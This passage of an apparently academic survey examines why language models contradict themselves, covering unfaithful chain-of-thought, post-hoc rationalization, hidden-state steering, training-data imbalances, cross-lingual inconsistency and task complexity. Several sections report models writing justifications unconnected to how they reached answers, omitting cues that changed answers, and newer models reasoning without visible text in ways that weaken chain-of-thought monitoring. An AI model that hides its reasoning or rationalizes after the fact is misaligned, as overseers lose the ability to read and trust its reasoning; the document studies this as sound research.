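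Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem for the low rates. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the filter and judged 2% ambiguous, which is higher than the unfaithfulness rate in nine of the table's 16 rows. For example, Claude with 64,000 thinking tokens usually said both that the city of Mérida was smaller than Pavlohrad and that Pavlohrad was smaller than Mérida. Spanish Wikipedia gives Mérida's area as about 27 square kilometres, while English Wikipedia gives about 59. But ambiguity can't explain most of GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% rate, which fell only to 12.81% when the prompt allowed "N/A" as an answer.

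### Altered facts and switched arguments

In the first pattern, a model changes a fact to suit the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking answered in all 25 attempts that the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*. In 23 of 25 attempts at a second question, it answered that *Puratchikkaaran* came out later. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 for the first question and after 1999 for the second. When asked only for the release date of *Puratchikkaaran*, Claude without extended thinking replied that it didn't know. With extended thinking, it gave dates from 1987 to 2013.

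In the second pattern, the facts stay the same but the argument changes, as in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the river and the salt flat. Similarly, when Gemini 1.5 Pro compared two Californian postcodes, it sometimes claimed that the numbers rise from west to east. When the question was reversed, it sometimes claimed that they rise from east to west.

A rival explanation for altered facts is that the wording of a question changes which facts the model recalls, and the model then reasons faithfully from them. Asking whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later than *Taal* could make the model more likely to recall a late date, even if it has not already chosen an answer. This explanation fits the film example about as well as rationalization does.

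Differences in recall explain switched arguments less well. Among the models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs showed switched arguments without altered facts. Another 52% showed altered facts without switched arguments, so differences in recall could still account for about half of the cases.

### Signs of an answer before the reasoning

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for the leaning inside Llama 3.3 70B. They trained linear probes, simple formulas applied to a hidden state, to predict how often the model would answer Yes to each type of question. The probes used hidden states from the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The best probe explained about 67% of the variation between question types when tested on properties left out of its training.

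This is only moderate evidence that the leaning comes first. The probe was chosen as the best from many layers and 11 positions in the prompt, which favours a high score. The properties left out of training also resembled others in the training data. A probe tested on the latitudes of US cities, for example, had been trained on questions about the latitudes of US counties. It may have learned to recognise "north of" questions without finding anything that influences the answer.

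Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested for such an influence by changing the hidden states. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of two-choice question. For each model and task, they averaged the hidden states just before the reasoning began, separately for responses that ended in Yes and in No. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

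w = μ_yes − μ_no

They scored new questions by how closely the hidden state pointed along *w*. They measured how well these scores predicted the answer using AUC, the probability that a response ending in Yes scores higher than one ending in No, so 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC was at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also raised accuracy most on logical deduction, which suggests that the models worked out more of those answers as they wrote.

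Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of *w* to the hidden state at every token the model wrote. This changed more answers than adding random vectors of the same size. In one case, the altered model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, it wrote true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The question's wording did not change, so rewording can't explain the invented facts.

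The experiment still doesn't show that the early state settles the answer in normal use, because the change continued throughout the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning behind some correct answers. Replacing it with a row of dots changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The early state therefore seems to incline the model strongly toward an answer that the text can still overturn. In a model trained to reason at length, adding *w* seldom changed the answer.

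### Post-hoc reasoning and spurious chains

*FAITHCOT-BENCH* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning can be unfaithful. In post-hoc reasoning, the model builds the steps to justify an answer it has already chosen. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

Two experts labelled 1,183 responses from four models to questions in logic, general knowledge, mathematics and biology, and judged 389 of them, about a third, unfaithful. They attributed 41.66% of these to post-hoc reasoning and 57.71% to spurious chains. The two most common of eight more specific signs were skipped steps (24.36%) and explanations that mention only the evidence for the chosen answer (19.74%).

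The reasoning was unfaithful in 52% of the wrong answers and 23% of the correct ones. Shen and colleagues also report that a more accurate model can be less faithful. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B was right more often than Llama-3.1-8B (88.6% against 75.3%), but more of its responses were unfaithful (26.0% against 22.0%). The difference in unfaithful responses is about three responses, based on an average of about 74 per model and subject.

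The labels depend on what the experts could see in the text. They might mark a brief but faithful explanation as unfaithful because it skips steps. They would probably accept Gemini's argument about hemispheres, which looks suspicious only when compared with its answer to the reversed question. The two experts agreed closely, but only after they discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by training a model on prompts that reveal the answer and ask for plausible reasoning, so the reasoning is known to be post-hoc.

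Arcuschin and colleagues found clear examples of spurious chains in correct solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for *n* = 1 and tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then claimed that a careful examination ruled out every larger *n*. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but Claude had not shown why. In a separate conversation, the same model judged that claim invalid. When models tried such problems again, they took an illogical shortcut 65% of the time, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

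Older models made cruder errors. In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection*, Liu, Sanyal and colleagues (2023) asked models which person a pronoun referred to. On one set of 50 questions, GPT-3.5 answered 86% correctly, but its reasoning contradicted itself or did not fit the answer in 60% of cases. Claude 3 Opus was equally accurate, but its reasoning had these faults in only 12% of cases. The models gave their answers before their reasons, so the reasons could not have produced the answers. Results were similar when the reasons came first.

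### Prior beliefs

A model's inclination towards an answer can be stronger on some questions than on others. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimated its strength from the probabilities a model gives to each option when it answers without reasoning. They call these probabilities the model's beliefs, and describe two ways in which a belief *B* could affect a response:

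P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

Here Q is the question, R the written reasoning and A the answer. The belief may influence the first factor, what the model writes, or the second, how it uses that text to choose an answer. Wan and colleagues measure the strength of a belief by its entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all options are equally likely. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of about 0.36.

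One study tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When Mistral's initial belief was strong, it wrote shorter reasoning, gave fewer reasons against the other options and more often argued for its original choice. If that choice was wrong, the reasoning usually failed to correct it. When the belief was weak, the model more often chose an answer that its reasoning did not support.

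These correlations don't prove that the belief biased the reasoning. An easy question would also produce a confident first choice, a short explanation and the same final answer. Confident errors are harder to explain by the question being easy, but the model may lack the facts it needs to correct them.

In one test of this, Wan and colleagues gave models the facts needed for a set of yes-or-no questions. They expected written reasoning to help more when the model did not have to recall the facts itself. With the facts supplied, the gain in accuracy from reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama-3-8B, but fell from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2-7B.

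A later benchmark, *DERELAB* (2026), found confirmation bias in newer open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Models answered two questions: whether a conclusion still holds after new evidence, and whether that evidence weakens it. Reversing the order of the questions tested whether some models said the evidence weakened the conclusion only to justify their previous answer. The bias was unchanged or larger in all six models tested.

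### Shorter reasoning

Developers often try to shorten a model's reasoning to save time and money. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, measured the side effects with a benchmark called ICBench. It covers three kinds of inconsistency:

- Inconsistency across task settings: the answer changes with the setting, for example when a question becomes multiple-choice.
- Inconsistency between training objectives and learned behaviour: a misleading cue changes the answer. The cue may be a user's guess, which tests for sycophancy, or a series of worked examples whose answer is always A.
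- Inconsistency between internal reasoning and self-explanation: the model's private reasoning disagrees with what it tells the user, or neither mentions a cue that changed the answer.

For the first two kinds, Yang and colleagues subtract the disagreement that occurs when the model answers the unaltered question repeatedly. If *p* is the disagreement between the original and altered versions, and *p*₀ the disagreement between repeated runs of the original, the score is:

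score = mean of max(0, *p* − *p*₀) / (1 − mean of *p*₀)

If every question had *p* = 0.5 and *p*₀ = 0.2, the score would be 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The formula sets negative differences to zero but keeps positive ones, so random variation can raise the score.

Among eight open reasoning models, the larger ones were usually more consistent. On questions from a 2024 mathematics competition whose settings had been changed, Qwen3-0.6B had an inconsistency score of 0.521 and Qwen3-14B had a score of 0.100. Size helped much less on questions that compared a model's stated opinions with the actions it chose, where every model scored between 0.31 and 0.41.

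Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B either skip their reasoning or stay within a token limit. All three kinds of inconsistency increased. Without reasoning, misleading cues changed answers nearly twice as often. With a token limit, the "internal reasoning" of Qwen3-8B shrank from 78% of its response to 33%, and the model mentioned influential cues less often. A shorter text has less room to mention cues, so the drop in mentions is weak evidence for the "scheming" that Yang and colleagues suspect. The internal reasoning is also written text, and it may be unfaithful to the computation behind it.

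### Newer models and reasoning without text

The models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, so their rates can't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. The evidence on newer models mainly concerns how much they can work out without writing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test could only solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

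OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and to some changes in network design. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence for the link with pretraining. The post also cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing each token.

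A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may still use written reasoning when it has some. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text.

This could make models more consistent, since a model that reliably works out both answers internally will not contradict itself. But when a model did contradict itself, people would have lost one way to find out why. In the film example, the written dates show exactly where the two responses diverge. From the two Yes answers alone, people could tell only that the responses conflict. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) raise the related safety concern that people could lose their current ability to read a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave.

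Reversed questions would also become a weaker test of faithfulness. They expose unfaithful reasoning only when it leads to a contradiction, so a model could pass by computing both answers correctly and then writing justifications unrelated to how it computed them.

Even visible reasoning often leaves out the cause of an answer. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for causes by editing the prompt. Gemma-3-27B, running without extended reasoning, misread a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30. They also tested reasoning models this way and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict from the chain of thought.

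*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. In the paper's tests, this made the reasoning more consistent with the output. However, reasoning that a model writes to justify an answer it has already chosen is also informative about that answer, so the reward alone does not ensure that the reasoning produced the answer.

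## Imbalances in the training data

When a model leans towards an answer before it writes any reasoning, one likely source is its training text, where some facts, labels, topics and languages appear thousands of times more often than others. This imbalance can cause contradictions in two ways. A model may give the same common answer to questions that need different answers, or it may learn enough to answer one question correctly but have to guess at a related one. The reversal curse is an extreme case, in which the training text gives a fact in one direction but never in the other.

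### Common facts that displace rare ones

In knowledge overshadowing, a common association suppresses a rarer one that shares its wording. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model gave a dead cat a 0% chance of being alive after someone put it in "Schrödinger's box" and opened the lid. When a longer question described a sealed box containing a dead cat and some radioactive material, the model answered 50%, which is the usual answer to Schrödinger's thought experiment, where the cat starts out alive.

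They measure the effect with two groups of training statements that have most of their words in common. The common group has *m* statements and the rare group has *n*, and each group has its own distinguishing detail and its own answer. Relative popularity P, relative length L and the relative hallucination rate R are then:

P = *m* / *n*

L = (tokens in the shared wording + tokens in the rare detail) / tokens in the rare detail

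R = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

In one example, a model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. The rare detail is one token, "singer", and the shared wording has six tokens, so L = 7. If a model gives the common answer to 90% of common questions and 45% of rare ones, R is 0.5. When R reaches 1, the rare detail no longer affects how often the model gives the common answer.

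The proposed law is that R rises with the logarithm of P:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

The constants α and P_c come from fitting the formula to experimental results. Under this law, multiplying P by a given factor always changes R by the same amount. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 multiplies P by five and raises R by α log 5, and so does going from 10:1 to 50:1. A few extra statements of a very rare fact should therefore lower R a lot. With 100 common statements, raising the number of rare ones from one to two lowers R as much as raising it from 10 to 20. Zhang and colleagues fit formulas of the same kind for L and for model size.

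To rule out false training statements as the cause, they trained models on sentences made of random tokens, with P between 2:1 and 100:1. The paper's main text puts this corpus at more than 19.6 million tokens, but its table of datasets lists 1.96 million. The smaller figure is more plausible because the appendix lists 11,800 synthetic samples, which would have to average about 1,660 tokens each to reach the larger one. Both figures are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to pretrain ordinary language models. The main text also describes pretraining from scratch, while the appendix refers to fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on the synthetic data.

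Much of the same team had published results on similar random-token data a year earlier, in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The table gives that paper's values of R, in percent.

| Model | Parameters | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
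| Pythia | 410 million | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Phi-2 | 2.8 billion | 72.5 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 99.0 | 88.7 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 76.6 | 85.2 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 88.8 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.6 |
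| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 90.3 |

R clearly rises with imbalance, but not quite as the law predicts. Increasing the imbalance from 25:1 to 50:1 doubles P, as does increasing it from 50:1 to 100:1, so both increases should raise R by the same amount. In eight of the nine models, the second increase raised R less. Many of the rates were already near 100% and had little room to rise, so the law is at best an approximation for moderate imbalances.

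### Which of these errors are contradictions

The 2025 paper also tests the law on models fine-tuned on invented facts written in ordinary English. The seven tasks included dates, locations, gender, negation and the order of events. The formulas fitted to the random tokens predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%.

Many of these errors were not contradictions. In the location task, a model trained on five events in Dubai for every one in Istanbul might place the Istanbul event in Dubai too. That answer is wrong, but it doesn't contradict the model's other answers, because two events can happen in the same city.

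The event-order task is closer to a test of consistency. In the common stories, A came before B and B before C, so A was the earliest event, while in the rare ones A came after B and B after C, so C was the earliest. Reversing both relations must change the answer, so a model that answers "Event A" to both versions has not accounted for the reversal.

The negation task is the most direct test. The training data described one person as a renowned physicist and another as not being one, so a model contradicts itself if it gives the same name when asked who is a renowned physicist and who is not. In the 2024 experiments, R on this task rose from 72.7% at 10:1 to 83.0% at 100:1 for Llama-2-7B, and from 73.6% to 88.3% for Mistral-7B. The statements with "not" were in the training data, so the models were failing to reproduce facts they had been trained on.

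OLMo-7B, an open model with public training text, shows a similar pattern outside these constructed datasets. When asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it listed Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Zhang and colleagues counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female AI scientists. They report only five prompts of this kind, too few to show how often the problem occurs.

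### Do larger models overshadow more?

Both papers conclude that overshadowing gets worse as models grow. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently, merging rare details into common patterns. The table only weakly supports an effect of size. Within the Pythia family, average R rose from 77.3% to 82.1% while the number of parameters rose more than seventeenfold. Most of the apparent size effect comes from comparing Pythia with other families, which also differ in training data and design. The 2025 paper compared model sizes only up to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also give examples from far larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, but they could not vary those models' size or training data.

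Larger models are better at recalling rare facts when no common answer competes with them. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for authenticity and relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ N + 0.46 log₁₀ W − 5.19)

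Here N is the number of parameters, apparently in billions, and W is the number of published works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) keeps the score between 0 and 1. For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the score is about 0.26 for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 0.81 for a 405-billion-parameter model. For preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32 works, the scores are about 0.04 and 0.35.

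The larger model does better on both topics, but the gap between the topics grows from about 0.22 to 0.47. A larger model may therefore still have learned only one of two related facts and have to guess the other. The formula explains about 60% of the variation in scores. The study can't prove that frequency was the cause, because Smith and colleagues did not control how any model was trained. However, *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites theoretical work that explains why a model with limited capacity would favour frequent facts over rare ones.

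These results are compatible with the overshadowing papers. Smith and colleagues let each model list the works it recalled best, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model would wrongly give a common answer to a question about something rarer. A large model could recall more rare facts than a small one and still give the common answer when the wording overlaps.

### Recovering the rarer answer

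An overshadowed fact may still be stored in the model. The 2025 paper tests this with contrastive decoding, a way of choosing tokens that needs no further training. The program hides a word in the prompt X to make a second prompt, X′. If the model's predictions barely change, the hidden word may be overshadowed, and the program then scores each likely next token *y* by how much the word raises its probability:

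score(*y*) = log p(*y* | X) − log p(*y* | X′)

Suppose the prompt asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, and X′ leaves out "African". If the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio has a probability of 0.30 with the word and 0.40 without it, his score is log 0.75, which is negative. A Nigerian researcher with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01 gets log 10 and wins, despite being less probable in the original prompt. (A real program scores tokens, not whole names.)

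On questions about the dates of invented events, contrastive decoding raised accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 39.5% to 61.2% for Mistral-7B. The models must therefore have already stored many of the rarer facts. Having Llama generate several answers and choose the most consistent one lowered its accuracy slightly, from 41.4% to 40.2%, as one would expect if the common answer was usually in the majority. Contrastive decoding also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.7% to 41.2%.

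### Shortcuts in logic problems

Answers can also be unevenly distributed in training data. If the right answer to most long problems is True, a model can score well by checking the length. Zhang, Li and colleagues found a cue of this kind in logic problems (*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, 2022).

Each problem lists some facts and if-then rules, followed by a query. For example, "Alice is smart" and "If smart, evil" together prove "Alice is evil". Problems have up to 30 adjectives, 120 rules and six steps of reasoning. The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues first set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one step of reasoning. This version solved every problem of up to ten steps, so BERT had enough capacity for the task.

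They then trained BERT on problems from two generators. The rule-first generator chose facts and rules at random and worked out the answers. The label-first generator marked each adjective True or False, then chose facts and rules to match. Both generators could produce any problem in the same space. The table gives accuracy in percent by the number of reasoning steps, and random guessing would score about 50%.

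| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified label-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

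The rules of logic are the same for every generator, so a model that had learned them would have passed all of these tests. Training on data from both generators didn't solve the problem: accuracy fell again when Zhang and colleagues changed the label-first generator so that more of its queries had several possible proofs.

One of the cues was the number of rules. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more True answers. In the rule-first data, the answer was True for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. Almost any method of sampling problems produces this tendency, so it isn't a mistake by the designers. But its strength differs between generators, so a model that relies on it does worse on problems from a new generator.

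One test of whether BERT relied on the number of rules used training problems selected so that this number no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. On problems that needed six reasoning steps, the original rule-first model scored 88.3% on the balanced data, down from 95.5% on the rule-first data. Training on the balanced data raised the score on label-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the failure remained.

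Removing every cue would be impractical. If a fraction *p* of the problems with some feature have the answer True, balancing them without shrinking the dataset means generating *k* times as many problems, where:

*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

About 91% of the problems with 15 facts had the answer True, which makes *k* about 5.5. Restricting these problems to a narrow range of average rule length raised the share to 97.5% and *k* to 20. Also requiring a specific number of rules raised the share to 99.1% and *k* to about 56.

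Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and did not look for contradictions, but the cue they found could cause contradictions. Adding irrelevant rules to a problem doesn't change the correct answer, but a model that relies on the number of rules might change its answer from False to True. The experiment also used a small model that answered in one forward pass, so it can't show how current models reason when they write out their steps.

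### Word overlap and probable answers

Datasets written by people contain cues too. Arakelyan mentions two that earlier studies found in natural language inference (NLI). One is word overlap. A model that relies on it predicts entailment because the premise and hypothesis share many words, so it could decide that "X is bigger than Y" entails "Y is bigger than X". It would also accept that the premise entails itself, which leaves it with two conclusions that cannot both be true.

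The other cue is in the hypothesis alone, so models can do well on some NLI datasets without seeing the premise. (The thesis says without the hypothesis, but the finding it cites is the reverse.) A model that relied on this cue might label "A man is asleep" a contradiction whether the premise is "A man is awake" or "A man is sleeping".

A language model can also favour an answer because its wording is probable. The MemoTrap dataset asks models to write familiar proverbs with unfamiliar endings, such as ending "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts". In the 2025 overshadowing paper, Llama-2-7B-chat did this correctly 28.8% of the time and Mistral-7B 31.3%. Having the models write out their reasoning raised the scores only to 30.1% and 35.2%.

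These models are old and small. For newer ones, the best evidence is Zhou and colleagues' finding that replacing familiar terms with neutral labels often changed models' answers to logic problems. They did not vary the training data, so the finding doesn't show that an imbalance in that data was responsible.

### Uneven labels and topics

Stance detection is the task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes something. If most training texts about nuclear power oppose it, a model may learn to answer "against" whenever the topic comes up. It could then label the same author as opposing both keeping nuclear plants open and closing them.

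*Topic-Guided Sampling For Data-Efficient Multi-Domain Stance Detection* (Arakelyan, Arora and Augenstein, 2023) presents a method meant to correct such imbalances by choosing a better training sample from 16 datasets. The method groups texts by topic and, within each group, repeatedly picks the text least similar to the average of those already chosen. The sample contains at most 10% of the data. The researchers then trained a model on it with an added objective that separates examples with different labels.

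They scored the model with macro-averaged F1, which counts rare labels as much as common ones. It averaged 69.1, 3.5 points above the previous best method. On datasets left out of training, it scored 59.4, a gain of 10.2 points. When they replaced the sample with a random one of the same size and the original label proportions, the scores fell to 64.0 and 50.4. When they instead removed the added objective, the scores fell less, to 65.6 and 54.6. The choice of training texts therefore seems to have mattered more than the objective.

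The sample was also more balanced. Across the 20 most common topics, the standard deviation in the number of texts fell from 4,094 to 64. Part of this fall is due to the smaller sample size, since a random 10% sample would have reduced the figure to about 409. The reason for the rest is less clear, because the published algorithm gives each topic group a quota proportional to its size. The program's selection of dissimilar texts may explain some of the effect.

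Arakelyan's thesis lists "reasoning consistency across domains" among the benefits, but the experiments never compared a model's answers with each other. They used F1, which compares predictions with an answer key. A higher F1 score reduces the number of contradictions possible, but does not show that the actual number fell. To measure consistency, the researchers would have needed to test the same text with pairs of opposite targets, such as opening and closing nuclear plants.

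### A test in Armenian

Some languages have almost no datasets for training or testing models. In *SynDARin*, Ghazaryan, Arakelyan and colleagues (2024) built one for Armenian from 300 matching pairs of English and Armenian Wikipedia paragraphs. They used GPT-4 to write ten multiple-choice questions about each English paragraph, then translated them into Armenian with Google Translate. Software then discarded questions whose translated answer did not appear in the Armenian paragraph or did not fit its meaning, which left 1,235 of the 3,000.

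The best model, Cohere's Command-R+, answered 70.9% of the test questions correctly, compared with 75% for native speakers. The human score suggests that some faulty questions remained, which may explain some of the models' errors. GPT-3.5 scored between 54% and 59%, depending on how many worked examples its prompt contained.

Ghazaryan and colleagues also checked for shortcuts. A smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 39.5% when they trained it on the full questions and paragraphs. Versions given only the question or only the paragraph scored 23.5% and 28.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The questions therefore seem to contain few cues that reveal the answer on their own.

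This dataset also measures only accuracy. Every Armenian question has an English original, so the researchers could have asked the models both versions and counted the conflicting answers, but they reported no such comparison.

### Contradictions across languages

Accuracy scores in two languages do set limits on how often a model contradicts itself. If each question has one right answer and the model's accuracy is *a*₁ in one language and *a*₂ in the other, the share of questions with conflicting answers must lie between:

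|*a*₁ − *a*₂| and min(1, 2 − *a*₁ − *a*₂)

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 60% of the same questions correctly in Armenian, its answers conflict on at least 20% and at most 60% of them. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on the same trivia questions in six languages. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower in languages other than English, so it must have given conflicting answers to roughly 7% or more of the questions. Larger models were more accurate, but the accuracy of several with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages.

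Making a model more accurate can automatically raise its consistency. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) controls for this by sorting pairs of answers into those with two, one or no correct answers, then comparing methods within each group. For questions with a single right answer, the pairs with no correct answer are the most informative because two wrong answers may agree or disagree, while two correct answers always agree and a correct answer never agrees with a wrong one.

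Questions of opinion avoid the problem because they have no answer key. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with few speakers. The table shows how often each model answered Yes in each language, and the share of ballot questions on which it gave the same answer in all four.

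| Model | Yes, German (%) | Yes, French (%) | Yes, Italian (%) | Yes, Romansh (%) | Same answer in all four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 | 97.9 |
| Claude | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 | 93.8 |
| Qwen | 45 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 83.3 |
| Grok | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek | 54 | 60 | 56 | 58 | 81.2 |
| Command A | 50 | 50 | 40 | 54 | 77.1 |
| Llama | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 | 58.3 |
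| Mistral | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 | 50.0 |

Qwen and Grok have the same score for different reasons. Grok answered No to most questions in every language. If it had answered at random at those rates, all four answers would still have matched on about 61% of votes. For Qwen, that figure is about 12%, so its agreement depends much more on the content of the questions.

Mistral's 82% in Romansh is based on only about 28 answers, because it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. Counting the refusals as No would reduce the figure to about 48%, still far above its 17% in German. The consistency scores exclude refusals, and this exclusion can only make a model look more consistent.

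*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that factual answers from four 2025 models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3, varied across languages. It sampled ten open-ended answers at each of two temperatures and compared how often each answer appeared. Random sampling accounts for some of the difference, which would appear even between two batches in the same language.

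A model can answer a question differently in two languages without contradicting itself. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the example of whether to tip at a restaurant. A typical answer would be yes in English and no in Japanese, because the customs differ. Both answers can be true if each assumes a different country. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) raises the same problem for medical tests that keep one country's answer key in every language. Training a model to match its answers across languages, as in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026), is safer for problems with numerical answers than for advice that varies by country.

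It is also unclear how many of the real contradictions come from a shortage of text in some languages. Mistral's answers changed most in Romansh, as expected if a shortage were the cause, but Llama's changed most in Italian, which has far more written text. The trivia study also found uneven results in languages that were part of a model's training data. A model may have learned a fact from English text but be unable to produce it in Italian, just as small models trained on one form of a statement could not complete another.

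## Task complexity

A model may have learned every fact needed to answer a question and still answer it inconsistently, because the question requires more work than the model can do reliably.

### What makes a task complex

Some tasks are complex because each step depends on the one before. In a running total, for example, one wrong subtotal makes all the later ones wrong. Other tasks are nested, so the model has to solve the inner part first, as in 5 × (8 − (2 + 1)). Nested negation is the equivalent in language, and it caused many of GPT-5.4's failures on CRTBench at the default setting. A large search space adds difficulty when only a few of the possible sequences of moves work. A task can also combine familiar parts in a new way. A model that has learned "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" may still fail to follow "jump twice".

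Whether a task is too complex for a model depends on the model's effective capacity. Arakelyan considers this capacity extremely hard to measure because it depends on the training algorithm as well as the network's design. BERT, for example, had enough capacity to solve logic problems step by step, but with ordinary training it learned shortcuts instead.

The number of steps in a task is not a reliable measure of how difficult it is for a model. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a disk-moving puzzle that takes 31 moves but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11.

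### How slips become contradictions

Suppose someone asks a model twice whether a bank account ended the month in credit. One question gives the opening balance and all 50 transactions, while the other gives a later balance and only the last 10. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time and any slip makes the final answer wrong, it answers the short version correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For the long version the probability is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The answers contradict each other when exactly one of them is wrong:

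0.904 × 0.395 + 0.096 × 0.605 ≈ 0.415

The model therefore gives contradictory answers about 41.5% of the time, although it rarely gets any single step wrong. If each slip reversed the answer instead, so that two slips cancelled out, the figure would be about 35%. Slips would also occur at different steps on different runs, so longer tasks could raise error-incoherence, the fraction of a model's error that comes from variation between runs.

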